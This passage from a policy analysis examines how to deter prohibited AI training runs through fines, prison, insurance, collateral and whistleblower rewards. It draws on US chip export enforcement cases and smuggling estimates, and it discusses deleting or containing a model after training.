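Wrongful convictions weaken deterrence because a company that may be punished anyway gains less by obeying. Suppose the authority has a 20 per cent chance of bringing a case against any developer, guilty or innocent, and courts acquit 20 per cent of guilty defendants and convict 10 per cent of innocent ones. The fine needed to deter Marram then rises from $5 billion to $7.1 billion, and a legal run carries an expected fine of about $143 million. Some developers would give up lawful work to avoid that risk.

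That drawback grows when the offence is vaguely defined. The definition of superintelligence in Sanders and Casar's bill includes any system that does many kinds of mental work at least as well as people, and any system that someone could easily alter to do so. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. A threshold in operations is a cruder measure of danger, but a developer can tell whether a run exceeds it.

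Very high penalties can also make punishment less likely. Eighteenth-century English juries often undervalued stolen goods so that a thief would not hang. Judges and regulators may be similarly reluctant to impose a fine that would close a major employer. Polinsky and Shavell point out that fines on companies also fall partly on shareholders and customers who did nothing wrong. If raising the fine from $5 billion to $20 billion reduces the chance of punishment from 20 to 4 per cent, the expected sanction falls from $1 billion to $800 million. Many cases would also end in a settlement, which a guilty company accepts only if it expects to do worse at trial.

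### When the worst violation costs no more

A single maximum penalty for every violation also gives someone who has already decided to break the rule no reason to avoid a worse violation. Harsher penalties for worse violations provide that reason, an effect economists call marginal deterrence. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a kidnapper deciding whether to kill the victim as well.

Suppose Marram can choose between a training run just above the legal limit, worth $1.2 billion, and one ten times as large, worth $2.5 billion. Either run carries a 20 per cent chance of a $5 billion fine, so the expected fine is $1 billion. Marram therefore expects to make $200 million from the smaller run and $1.5 billion from the larger one, and it chooses the larger.

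Making the fine rise with the size of the run can also fail if the company's assets are limited. If Marram could pay at most $10 billion, it would still expect a $500 million profit from the larger run. The authority would have to fine the smaller run less than $3.5 billion to make it more attractive than the larger one, but more than $6 billion to deter it altogether, so no fine can do both.

A higher chance of detection for the larger run would solve the problem. If that chance were 30 per cent, the $10 billion fine would have an expected value of $3 billion, which would deter the larger run and leave the authority free to set a fine above $6 billion for the smaller one. Large clusters are easier to find than small ones, so enforcing compute rules already provides some marginal deterrence, at least between runs of very different sizes.

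The same reasoning applies after the run, because a developer who already faces dissolution has nothing more to lose by releasing the weights or lying to inspectors. The law therefore needs to hold back some punishment for developers who make things worse, or offer leniency to those who don't.

### Certain punishment or severe punishment

In Becker's simplest model, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling the fine. People who dislike risk should respond more to severity than to certainty. In Shavell's example, a 20 per cent chance of losing $1,000 deters them more than a 40 per cent chance of losing $500. Becker knew that judges and other experienced people generally believed certainty matters more, and remarked that none of the prominent theories of crime explained why.

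The evidence mostly supports the judges. In *Deterrence*, a review for economists, the criminologist Nagin (2013) found that studies of police presence consistently show a deterrent effect, while lengthening already long prison sentences has at most a modest one. A review published by NSI (2024) also ranks the certainty of punishment first, followed by its speed and then its severity.

In a later chapter under the same title, Nagin singles out five studies of imprisonment as convincing, three of which found no deterrent effect. In Richmond, Virginia, much longer federal sentences for gun crimes made no apparent difference. In Florida, offending barely changed when young people turned 18 and began to face adult courts. In a national survey, young men put the chance of jail for car theft 5.2 percentage points higher, on average, once they reached adulthood, but there was no convincing sign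 that they offended less.

The other two studies found an effect. Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two serious convictions faced at least 25 years in prison for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20 per cent lower than that of a similar group with one such conviction, although the cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit. The last study, a randomised trial with people who hadn't paid court-ordered fines, found that the imminent threat of even a short time in jail was a powerful incentive to pay. Nagin takes this as a reminder that certain punishment deters only if it is unpleasant. Even a certain fine of $1 million would be a trivial cost for an AI training run worth $1 billion.

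Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of what follows. One possible reason is that people can lose their reputation and their job when they are arrested, whatever the court later decides.

None of the five studies looked at a company planning a training run. A company may well pay more attention to the size of a fine than a young car thief does to the length of a sentence, because it plans large runs months ahead and has lawyers who can read the statute and estimate the odds of a penalty. But Trout expects overconfidence to be common among the founders of young AI companies, and a founder who is sure that nobody will find out is not deterred by a large fine. Polinsky and Shavell note that deterrence depends on how likely violators think they are to be caught. That perception may take some time to reflect a new inspection programme.

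Discovery itself can also harm a company, much as an arrest can harm a person before any conviction. Customers may leave and chip suppliers may become wary long before a court sets a fine. A company with few customers and enough chips would suffer less.

The strongest reason to prefer certainty for companies is that they can pay only so much, and this reason doesn't depend on studies of street crime. At a 90 per cent chance of punishment, the fine needed to deter Marram is $1.1 billion. Many companies could pay that, and a court might be willing to impose it. At a 1 per cent chance, the fine rises to $100 billion, which almost no company could pay.

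### Penalties that reach people and future business

When a company can't pay a large enough fine, the law can punish the people who run it. Polinsky and Shavell recommend using fines first, because prison is expensive, and adding prison when the violator can't pay more. They also see a case for imprisoning employees even if the company could pay the whole fine. A company can only punish its employees financially, such as by withholding pay or firing them, and a manager who expects to make a fortune from a forbidden model may accept that risk.

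Unlike a fine, prison threatens a founder with no savings as much as a rich one. Nagin's evidence suggests that raising the sentence from five years to the proposed 20 would add little deterrence, and that a shorter sentence with a better chance of conviction would deter more. Prosecutors would also have to prove who knew what the cluster was computing, which may be hard in a large company, though the threat of prison gives engineers a reason to refuse the work or to testify.

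The authority can also take away a company's future access to compute. For a judgment-proof company, this may be the largest penalty available. If Marram has $800 million in assets but expects $6 billion in profits from later, lawful work, a 20 per cent chance of permanent exclusion has an expected cost of $1.2 billion, which is more than it expects to gain from the run. The threat would not deter a company founded only to build the forbidden model, since it has no lawful business to lose.

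Exclusion also removes the company's ability to offend again, which Polinsky and Shavell call incapacitation. The right length of exclusion for incapacitation, unlike for deterrence, doesn't depend on how likely the authority was to catch the company.

### Self-reporting and whistleblowers

An authority can learn of violations it hasn't detected by setting a lower fine for those who confess. Polinsky and Shavell show that this discount barely weakens deterrence. If Marram keeps quiet, it faces a 20 per cent chance of a $5 billion fine, which is an expected fine of $1 billion. If the fine for a confessed violation is $990 million and Marram could pay either fine, it does slightly better by confessing, but it still loses almost as much by breaking the rule as it would without the discount.

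The authority saves the cost of an investigation. It also hears about the violation earlier, which can limit the damage, as prompt notice of an oil spill helps to contain it. With a forbidden model, the authority might find out before anyone has copied the weights.

With assets of only $800 million, Marram expects to lose $160 million by staying silent, so the fine for confessing would have to be lower than that. The discount also has to grow over time. A company that has finished the run and thinks the remaining chance of punishment is 10 per cent would confess only for a fine below $500 million, even if it could pay the full fine. A developer who knows that the offer will improve may wait, so the authority might do better to offer the best terms only for a short period after the violation.

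Employees can report a run that the company keeps secret. Suppose 50 people know what the cluster is doing, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of telling the authority. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 per cent. If a report always led to punishment, the fine needed to deter Marram would fall from $5 billion to about $1.6 billion. The chances are not independent in practice, because colleagues share loyalties and a company can choose its most committed staff for a secret project. Still, an organisation that needs dozens of specialists is at greater risk from informants than a lone burglar is.

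Paying whistleblowers could raise the 2 per cent. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers but doesn't pay them. Because its maximum penalty is $1 million, a 30 per cent reward would be at most $300,000, which is little compensation for an AI researcher who might never work in the industry again.

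Polinsky and Shavell explain why the state can't leave detection entirely to people seeking rewards. Too many might hunt for the same violators. Private investigators also can't be allowed to use force, and they may not recover the cost of building large databases. These objections apply mainly to outsiders who would have to search for violations, not to an engineer who already knows about the run. But high rewards tempt people to accuse the innocent, so the authority would have to check each report against records or snapshots before acting on it.

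### Compulsory insurance

Insurance deals with judgment-proofness by ensuring that someone can pay for the harm. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a system modelled on the one for nuclear power. Only the developer of an advanced model would be liable for a catastrophe, whether or not it had been careless. The law would cap this liability so that insurers could cover it, and would require the developer to buy the insurance.

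Insurance affects developers' behaviour through the premium. If a model has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of causing a $200 billion loss, the premium has to be at least $200 million a year. A safety measure that halves the risk saves the developer $100 million a year, if the insurer can tell that it works. Trout argues that this matters especially in AI because the developers who succeed may be the ones who most underestimate the danger. A premium makes them pay for the risk even if they don't believe in it.

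Insurers also inspect, as in the American nuclear industry, where they send specialised engineers to power plants. Members of one insurance mutual must join an industry body that makes its own inspections. When one utility did not act on that body's warnings, the body shared them with the utility's board and the national regulator, and the utility's two top executives lost their jobs.

The main objection is moral hazard, because a company that has passed its losses to an insurer has less reason to avoid them. This is the central question of Trout's 2025 paper, which reports failures in which insurers set prices too low to win customers or encouraged box-ticking. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company that did not fund the paper, concludes that a mandate covering only catastrophic risks would be better than a broad one that includes routine risks. The policy would also encourage a single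 specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers, and bar a developer from insuring itself through its own subsidiary.

Even a good insurance mandate does more to make licensed developers careful than to stop forbidden projects. Marram would be unlikely to ask an insurer to inspect a training run it wanted to hide. Insurance could help against Marram only if cloud providers had to see a valid policy before renting out a large cluster. Policies would also have to exclude fines for deliberate violations, because a fine does little to deter a company that can insure against it.

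### Collateral posted in advance

A deposit avoids both the delay and the problem of missing assets, because the developer has already handed over the money. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) proposes that developers place a large sum with an independent custodian before deploying artificial general intelligence, a system that could do all human cognitive work. Developers would forfeit the deposit if they deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong.

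Tan starts with a race between two developers in which the winner takes everything. V is the value of the prize, π the chance that the system is safe, I the cost of deploying it and D the loss each developer suffers in a catastrophe. The leader's expected payoff is πV − (1 − π)D − I. The follower gets no prize but suffers the same loss in a catastrophe, so its expected payoff is −(1 − π)D. Since the catastrophe term is the same for both, being first is better whenever πV > I, however large D is.

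This result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy an equally risky system if the leader waits. Tan cites an earlier model, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which both sides hold back if the danger outweighs the advantage of being first. That model describes the choice before a race has begun.

Collateral falls only on the leader, so its effect doesn't cancel out. Tan calculates that it would have to equal 2D, where D is the loss to each side, to make the leader as cautious as someone who cared about both sides' losses. If each side would lose $500 billion, that is $1 trillion. In Tan's formula, the leader forfeits the collateral only if the system turns out to be unsafe, while under the proposed rule the leader forfeits it for any uncertified deployment. If forfeiture is certain, the deposit needs to cover only the expected loss to both sides. With a 90 per cent chance of safety,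 that is 10 per cent of $1 trillion, or $100 billion. Shavell described this advantage of act-based sanctions, which can be smaller than sanctions imposed only when harm occurs.

No deposit would be large enough for an existential catastrophe, as Tan accepts. Nobody would be left afterwards to receive the money, and no court could collect whatever the developer still owed. A penalty triggered by the catastrophe itself could therefore never be enforced, so the trigger has to be the uncertified deployment. Tan argues that the deposit can still reduce the risk beforehand, because a developer can't tell whether a failure would be survivable, and the same safety work guards against both survivable and unsurvivable failures. That is plausible for a developer who takes certification seriously, but the deposit gives no protection against one who decides to forfeit it.

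Tan notes that even a very large deposit may be worth forfeiting if losing the race means losing all influence over the future. Sharing the prize would weaken this motive, but with the numbers above and a deployment cost of $10 billion, removing it would require giving the loser about 45 per cent of the prize. Fear of the catastrophe can also make a developer harder to deter. A developer that believes its own system is 90 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's only 80 per cent sees a $50 billion benefit in going first, which offsets half of the $100 billion deposit.

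## What chip export enforcement has achieved

There is no ban on training runs to enforce yet, so the closest real experience comes from US export controls on chips, which the government enforces by refusing some sales in advance and prosecuting illegal ones afterward.

### What the law threatens

Anyone who wilfully breaks the export rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation, according to the *Penalties* page of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Without a criminal trial, BIS can also impose a civil penalty of up to $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. At $30,000 per chip, twice the value is greater for shipments of seven or more chips.

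BIS can also deny a company its export privileges. The company then may not legally take part in any transaction covered by the export rules, and no one else may take part in such a transaction with it. After certain criminal convictions, the denial can last ten years. To stop a violation that is imminent or under way, BIS can issue a temporary denial order for up to 180 days without hearing from the company first.

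In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, Peters (2026), who runs export enforcement at BIS, told Congress that the financial penalties are too small to deter violations. Peters noted that the law on arms exports allows penalties of about $1.2 million per unlawful transaction. That comparison matters only for small shipments, since a $100 million sale of AI servers already carries a maximum civil penalty of $200 million.

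Congress is considering higher penalties and more time to bring cases. The House bill *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* would raise the maximum civil penalty to $1.2 million or four times the transaction value. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 44 to 0 in April 2026. A Senate version from June is still in committee, according to BillTrack50's *A bill to amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*. Another bill would give the authorities ten years instead of five to bring a case, according to the Office of Rep. Ryan Mackenzie's *Mackenzie, Castro Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement* (2026).

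### Larger penalties, mostly for other goods

BIS imposed $16 million in penalties in 2024 and $324 million in 2025, according to Kessler's *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026). By July 2026, its administrative penalties for the year were already double those of 2025. The Washington think tank CSIS warns in *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (September 2026) that the pending bills could raise penalties further. CSIS puts fines at three times their recent average, according to a summary by Newsroom America.

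Kessler's twentyfold increase looks so large because penalties were low in 2024. In 2023, a single settlement with the disk-drive maker Seagate came to $300 million. One or two big cases can make up most of a year's total, so the totals are a poor measure of how many violators BIS catches.

The recent big settlements also did not involve smuggled AI chips. In July 2025, Cadence Design Systems agreed to plead guilty over sales of chip-design tools to a Chinese military university. Employees in China had rerouted sales through front companies, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. Cadence paid more than $140 million, $95 million of it to BIS. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$140 million penalty for illegal exports*, the criminal penalty was 20 per cent below the legal maximum, although the parent company hadn't voluntarily reported the misconduct. The sales ran from 2015 to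 2021, so the punishment came about four years after the last offence.

In February 2026, Applied Materials settled for $252 million over chip-making equipment it had exported to a company on the US government's restricted list. Peters calls this the statutory maximum, which implies that the equipment was worth $126 million. The penalty was less than 1 per cent of Applied Materials' annual revenue of about $28 billion.

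CSIS reports that government training and outreach to exporters slowed while penalties rose. Powers (2026) describes the same shift in *Mind the Gap* and warns about the burden on companies. Less outreach can weaken deterrence, because companies that don't know a rule applies to them won't weigh the penalty for breaking it.

### The AI chip cases

Operation Gatekeeper, which the Justice Department announced in December 2025, has produced convictions. Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling. They had used false shipping papers to export or try to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Prosecutors charged two other businessmen, and authorities seized more than $50 million in chips and cash. The seizures also prevented the seized chips from reaching a buyer.

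The owner pleaded guilty in October 2025, about five months after the last shipments. That is fast for a criminal case, but 20,000 H100 chips can perform 10^26 operations in that time.

In the largest case, which is still an allegation, prosecutors in March 2026 charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with diverting servers worth about $2.5 billion to China (Choudhury 2026, *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*). Prosecutors say the real servers had already left for China when US inspectors saw replicas of them. Avellar and Grunewald note that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

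A new indictment on 8 December added Shuwei Shao, a Chinese citizen who allegedly financed the purchases and arranged the onward shipment (Justice Department, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). It alleges that some servers were for Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and its customers. The US attorney said some customers had ties to the Chinese military (Oreskovic, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, 2026). The charges do not accuse Nvidia of direct involvement. Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, is awaiting trial (The Korea Times, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*, 2026).

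*US Charges Three Men Over Alleged $2.5 Billion Nvidia Server Diversion* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the equipment included Nvidia's B200 chips. B200s belong to the Blackwell generation, which Nvidia launched in December 2024, so the first charges came at most about 15 months after the first B200 shipment. Super Micro's shares fell 20 per cent the day after prosecutors announced those charges, so its shareholders lost money before any verdict, even though the defendants were individuals.

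In the most recent large case, the FBI arrested Greg Lui, who owns a California technology company, on 1 October 2026. The Justice Department alleges that Lui used false paperwork and shipments through third countries to smuggle servers worth more than $300 million to China (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). An FBI official alleged that the buyer was the Chinese government.

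| Case | Goods | Sum | Date of plea, settlement or charge | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | Chip-design tools | More than $140 million paid | July 2025 | Guilty plea and civil settlement |
| Operation Gatekeeper | H100 and H200 chips | At least $160 million in chips | October 2025 | Guilty pleas; other defendants charged |
| Applied Materials | Chip-making equipment | $252 million paid | February 2026 | Civil settlement |
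| Super Micro defendants | AI servers | About $2.5 billion in servers | March and December 2026 | Allegations |
| Greg Lui | AI servers | More than $300 million in servers | October 2026 | Allegations |

The companies that have paid nine-figure penalties are established American firms with assets, lawyers and a business to protect. The AI chip cases mostly involve individuals and intermediaries, and nobody yet knows how much money the authorities will recover from them.

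### What BIS has to work with

BIS's enforcement unit has a budget of $122 million for fiscal year 2026 and 299 positions, 25 of them for officials overseas. The servers in the Super Micro case were allegedly worth 20 times that budget. Kessler says his officials have more leads than they can handle. In the CNAS paper *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) counted only six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia, and cited a report that BIS had two Mandarin speakers on its own staff in 2024. Chinese law and a US-China agreement also reportedly limit what BIS can investigate inside China.

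The U.S. Congress gave the whole bureau $235 million for fiscal 2026. For 2027 the bureau has asked for $450 million, which would pay for 290 more enforcement agents, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The enforcement unit's share would rise to $301 million and its staff to 669, with 65 officials overseas. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $414.2 million for the bureau.

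Officials argue that enforcement pays for itself. Peters told Congress that in fiscal 2025 the enforcement unit cost $87 million and brought in $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. Roll Call (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the same argument for the new agents.

Revenue is a poor measure of deterrence, because a programme that deterred everyone would collect nothing. An agency that has to earn its budget may also pass over a broker whose money is abroad in favour of a rich company that will settle, even if the broker is moving more AI chips. BIS's $95 million from Cadence alone equals about half of the $192 million in criminal and administrative penalties that Peters reported for the year.

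### How many chips get through

Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Their probabilistic model extrapolates from known cases and allows for the possibility that some reports are unreliable.

Several kinds of evidence point to a large trade in smuggled chips. Six news outlets independently reported large-scale smuggling, including a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s. Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The quantities sellers gave implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s, though Grunewald and Fist call this data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate their stock, and several can advertise the same chips.

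The paper says the evidence "strongly suggests" that at least 100,000 chips were smuggled, but its range, which starts at a tenth of that, is the better guide. In 2023, the same two researchers estimated only a 50 per cent chance that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled in 2024. Their later median is 11 times higher, which shows how much such estimates depend on the cases that journalists happen to find.

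The median estimate is that smuggled chips made up 10 per cent of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a range from 1 to 40 per cent. Smuggling has probably changed since then. In April 2025 the United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had been selling to China legally, which gave buyers another reason to turn to smugglers.

At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. He maintained that the company had complied with the export rules (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). His testimony confirms that smuggling happens but doesn't show how much. Senators are considering subpoenas for members of Nvidia's board, so more evidence may follow (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

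### Why prosecutions don't give a detection rate

The detection rate is the number of violations discovered divided by the number committed. Prosecutions help show how many violations were discovered but provide almost no information about how many were committed.

The order for 2,400 H100s works out at $50,000 per chip, including a share of the server. At that price, the three AI chip cases together would involve about 59,000 chips. Suppose the cases cover two years of smuggling, and every allegation is true:

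| Chips smuggled per year | Total over two years | Share in the three cases |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 60,000 | 99% |
| 140,000 | 280,000 | 21% |
| 300,000 | 600,000 | 10% |

All three rows are compatible with Grunewald and Fist's range. The middle row depends on one case, because without the Super Micro allegations the share falls from 21 to about 3 per cent. If only the chips in the Gatekeeper guilty pleas are counted, it is about 1 per cent. The calculation is also partly circular, because it divides known cases by an estimate extrapolated from known cases.

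A rising number of prosecutions is just as hard to interpret. If prosecutors charge five smugglers one year and ten the next, they may have become twice as good at catching smugglers, or there may be twice as many to catch. Cases also take months or years to build, so prosecutions in 2026 partly reflect smuggling and investigations from 2024 and 2025.

Random return requests would give BIS a better estimate of how many chips have gone missing. If BIS chose 1,000 chips at random and the owners of 50 could neither produce them nor give a good explanation, it could estimate that about 5 per cent had gone missing. It could then compare that estimate with the number of diverted chips its ordinary investigations had found.

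### What a seller has to know

Nvidia and the server makers are responsible for a resale only if they know of the diversion or deliberately avoid finding out, so their responsibility depends largely on when they have to investigate. Avellar and Grunewald explain that warning signs in a transaction, which lawyers call red flags, oblige an exporter to ask questions.

Foreign resellers are liable too, because US export law applies to the goods wherever they go. BIS can impose civil penalties on them unilaterally, but the Justice Department usually needs another government to arrest and extradite them before they can be imprisoned.

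Criminal liability requires a wilful violation. BIS can impose civil penalties on a seller without proving knowledge, but Grunewald and Fist write that it is reportedly reluctant to do so. They conclude that companies have an incentive to do only the minimum checks needed to avoid legal trouble, and that American chip firms therefore often don't know where their products end up. A 2024 report by the majority staff of a Senate subcommittee recommended that BIS charge companies with knowing violations when they fail to investigate red flags and their products are then diverted. The Cadence settlement was a step in that direction because it relied on what the company had reason to know.

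The standard affects a seller's decision to check its resellers. Suppose a company sells $20 million of servers to each of 100 resellers at a 20 per cent margin, and five of them divert their servers to China. Thorough checks would cost $5 million and identify all five. The company would then have to refuse $100 million in sales and lose $20 million in profit, so checking would cost it $25 million in total.

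If the seller is liable only for diversions it knows about, and the five orders look ordinary, it is $25 million better off without the checks. If it is liable for every diversion, with a 20 per cent chance each time of paying twice the order's value, its expected penalty is $40 million, so checking would be cheaper.

The duty to follow up red flags narrows this gap, because some diversions look suspicious even to a seller who isn't searching for them. But a company that collects little information about its customers sees few red flags. Location tracking could change this, because once Nvidia's software reports that a customer's chips have moved, Nvidia has a warning it must act on.

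Making sellers liable for every diversion also has drawbacks. Huang testified that diverted chips probably leak from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer", Oreskovic reported. He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). A seller can't check buyers it has never heard of, and if it were liable for their violations anyway, it might stop selling to small resellers or to whole countries, and many honest customers would lose access. A compromise would be to make the seller liable unless it had carried out a specified set of checks and required its distributors to do the same. Grunewald and Fist recommend such requirements for distributors but don't tie them to liability in this way.

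Nvidia refuses some buyers under the present rules, and it put Megaspeed on a do-not-ship list before the December indictment. It is hard to tell how much of that caution comes from fear of penalties and how much from attention in Congress.

### The smuggler's arithmetic

A trader who smuggles chips worth V at a margin m gains mV. If the penalty is k times the value, the authorities collect a share c of it and the chance of punishment is p, the expected penalty is p × c × k × V. The trade stops paying when

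p > m/(k × c).

The value of the shipment cancels out, so on these assumptions a large shipment needs no higher chance of punishment than a small one. With a 30 per cent margin and a penalty of twice the value, collected in full, the chance of punishment has to exceed 0.3/2, or 15 per cent. The table varies the margin and the share collected:

| Margin | All of the penalty collected | Half collected | A tenth collected |
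|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| 30% | 15% | 30% | Impossible |
| 60% | 30% | 60% | Impossible |

"Impossible" means that the required chance of punishment is above 100 per cent, so the trader would profit even if punishment were certain. The legal penalty is the same in every column, but a broker who keeps money abroad or works through a shell company may belong in the last column.

The pending bills would double the penalty from two to four times the shipment's value. For a trader with a 30 per cent margin who can pay in full, that would halve the chance of punishment needed to deter, from 15 to 7.5 per cent. If the same trader could pay only 40 per cent of the shipment's value, the chance needed would stay at 75 per cent, because the trader could lose no more than that 40 per cent under either law.

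Prison helps deter traders who can't pay a large enough fine. Suppose a trader with $1 million in assets would make $1.5 million on a $5 million shipment and would give up $10 million, if they had it, to avoid the likely prison sentence. A fine alone can't deter them because they can lose at most $1 million. Adding prison raises the loss to $11 million, so a 14 per cent chance of punishment is enough. The threat of prison works only on traders within reach of American courts or of a government willing to extradite them.

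Repeated smuggling is riskier than these figures suggest if investigators who catch a trader can also prove the earlier shipments. Suppose each shipment is worth V, earns a profit of 0.3V and has a 5 per cent chance of exposing the trader, who then pays twice the value of everything shipped so far. The first shipment adds an expected penalty of 0.1V, the second 0.2V and the third 0.3V, which cancels the third shipment's profit. A careful trader would stop after two. The proposed ten-year limit on bringing cases would help by keeping old shipments punishable for longer. However, another trader can take over the business, and a trader who uses a separate company for each deal may keep investigators from connecting the shipments.

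### Traders and developers

The maximum prison sentence for export violations has been 20 years since 2018, before the United States controlled AI chips. Smuggling still grew. Grunewald and Fist found that reports from 2023 described deals for tens of chips, while later reports described hundreds or thousands at a time. The threat of a long sentence clearly didn't stop the trade, which fits Nagin's conclusion that the certainty of being caught matters more than the severity of the punishment.

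Prices hint that traders saw little risk in smuggling chips. Grunewald and Fist report that smuggled chips in 2024 cost little more than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks. Suppose traders bought chips at the ordinary price and sold them for 10 per cent more. By the formula above, a trader who expected to pay the whole penalty would stay in business only if the chance of punishment seemed below 5 per cent. Either traders thought punishment was very unlikely, or they doubted that anyone could make them pay the penalty.

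Most of the prosecutions came later, so the price of smuggled chips would also help test whether they deterred smuggling. If traders now fear punishment more, buyers should be paying a larger premium or waiting longer. A larger premium alone wouldn't prove deterrence, because a chip shortage would also raise prices.

Established companies are easier to deter because BIS can find them, collect penalties and threaten their future exports, but there is little evidence that even they have been deterred. Kessler said that many businesses used to treat export penalties as a cost of doing business and that this has changed, but he was asking Congress for more money at the time. The sums collected don't measure how many companies changed their behaviour.

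The experience with traders is a weaker guide to how AI developers would behave, because a developer can gain far more from the same chips. Suppose Marram, a developer, buys 20,000 smuggled chips for $1 billion, and the trader makes a profit of $300 million. If each faces a 20 per cent chance of a $2 billion penalty, the expected loss is $400 million, which is more than the trader's profit and enough to deter it. Marram expects to earn $1 billion from the forbidden model after paying for the chips, so it goes ahead unless the chance of punishment is above 50 per cent. If it expected to earn $3 billion after paying for the chips, even certain punishment wouldn't deter it.

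A trader can also stop smuggling chips and sell something else, but a developer who has built a company around one model can't switch as easily. The two offences leave different evidence, since smuggling involves payments, freight companies and boxes with serial numbers that somebody may later ask to see, while a developer can train a model inside a single building with its own staff.

Punishing traders can still restrain developers indirectly by making chips harder to get. This effect depends on how many chips fail to arrive, regardless of what happens to the traders. Hao Global's guilty plea, for example, did not disable the chips it had already delivered. Smuggling is also only one source of supply. On Grunewald and Fist's median estimate, stopping all smuggling in 2024 would still have left China with about 90 per cent of the training compute it acquired that year, from its own chipmakers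 and legal imports.

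## What can be undone once a model has been trained

When refusals fail and penalties don't deter, an authority may discover a forbidden model only after the developer has trained it. The authority can still seize the chips, switch off the public service and dissolve the company. It can also destroy the weights if it finds every copy. But it can't make the engineers forget how they trained the model or remove what other models have already learned from its answers.

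### Why a finished model is hard to contain

Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is Grok 4's, which used about 5 × 10^26 operations. At the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier, that would occupy about 145,000 H100s for 100 days. The compute used in the largest runs grows about fivefold a year, so there are probably bigger runs that nobody has disclosed.

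Running a model takes much less hardware than training one, even when the model is very large. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is the first open model with 2.8 trillion weights, according to Kimi. The file is about 1.6 terabytes, so it fits on a single hard drive, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in just over 20 minutes. One server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has enough memory to run it. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for serving many users, according to the cloud company Northflank. If a B300 is worth about two and a half H100s, that is roughly a thousandth of the hardware in the Grok 4 calculation. This ratio is only a rough guide because it compares different models.

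Stealing a model also saves more compute than its final training run used. Denain and Wu (2026) explain in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that most of developers' research compute goes to other things, such as experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. If the final run makes up a quarter of the total, someone who steals a model trained with 10^26 operations avoids having to perform 4 × 10^26 operations.

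For the same reason, deleting the weights sets a developer back less than one might expect. Engineers who remember which ideas worked can repeat the final run without repeating the experiments. In this example, that would take 10^26 operations, a quarter of what the original project used.

### Stopping an unfinished run

If the authority stops Marram's rented cluster on day 100, through the cloud provider or the chips' licences, its order also has to cover the unfinished weights Marram has saved. Marram could use them to finish the model on its own 2,000 chips in about 450 days, whereas starting again on those chips would take about 1,450.

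The unfinished weights may already be useful. By day 100 the model has been trained with about 7 × 10^25 operations, seven times the EU's threshold for a high-impact model. If an authority assumes that stopping the run means no model exists, it could leave a fairly capable one on Marram's servers.

### Orders to delete a model

For a while after training, the weights are often only on the developer's own machines, and an order to delete them can still work. There is some precedent for such an order. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made several companies delete models they built with improperly obtained data.

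In 2021 the photo-app company Everalbum settled charges that it had misled users about facial recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. It had to delete photos as well as the facial recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built on data that its app had collected from children without their parents' consent. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a similar order, which also required it to tell other companies to delete what they had received.

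The FTC's deletion orders take away what a company gained by breaking the law. But the FTC's authority comes from rules on consumer protection and privacy, and a training run can exceed a compute limit without deceiving any consumer. A regulator enforcing a compute limit would probably need a new legal power to order a model's deletion.

It would also have to find out whether the developer obeyed. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. That is a reasonable safeguard when a company wants to stay in business and fears a perjury charge, but Marram has already hidden a training run from the authorities, so its sworn statement might not be reliable.

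An inspector can prove that a particular machine no longer holds a model's weights by filling its entire storage with random data and then asking for all of it back. If the machine returns everything correctly, it has no room left for the weights. The test can't show whether someone copied the weights to another drive beforehand.

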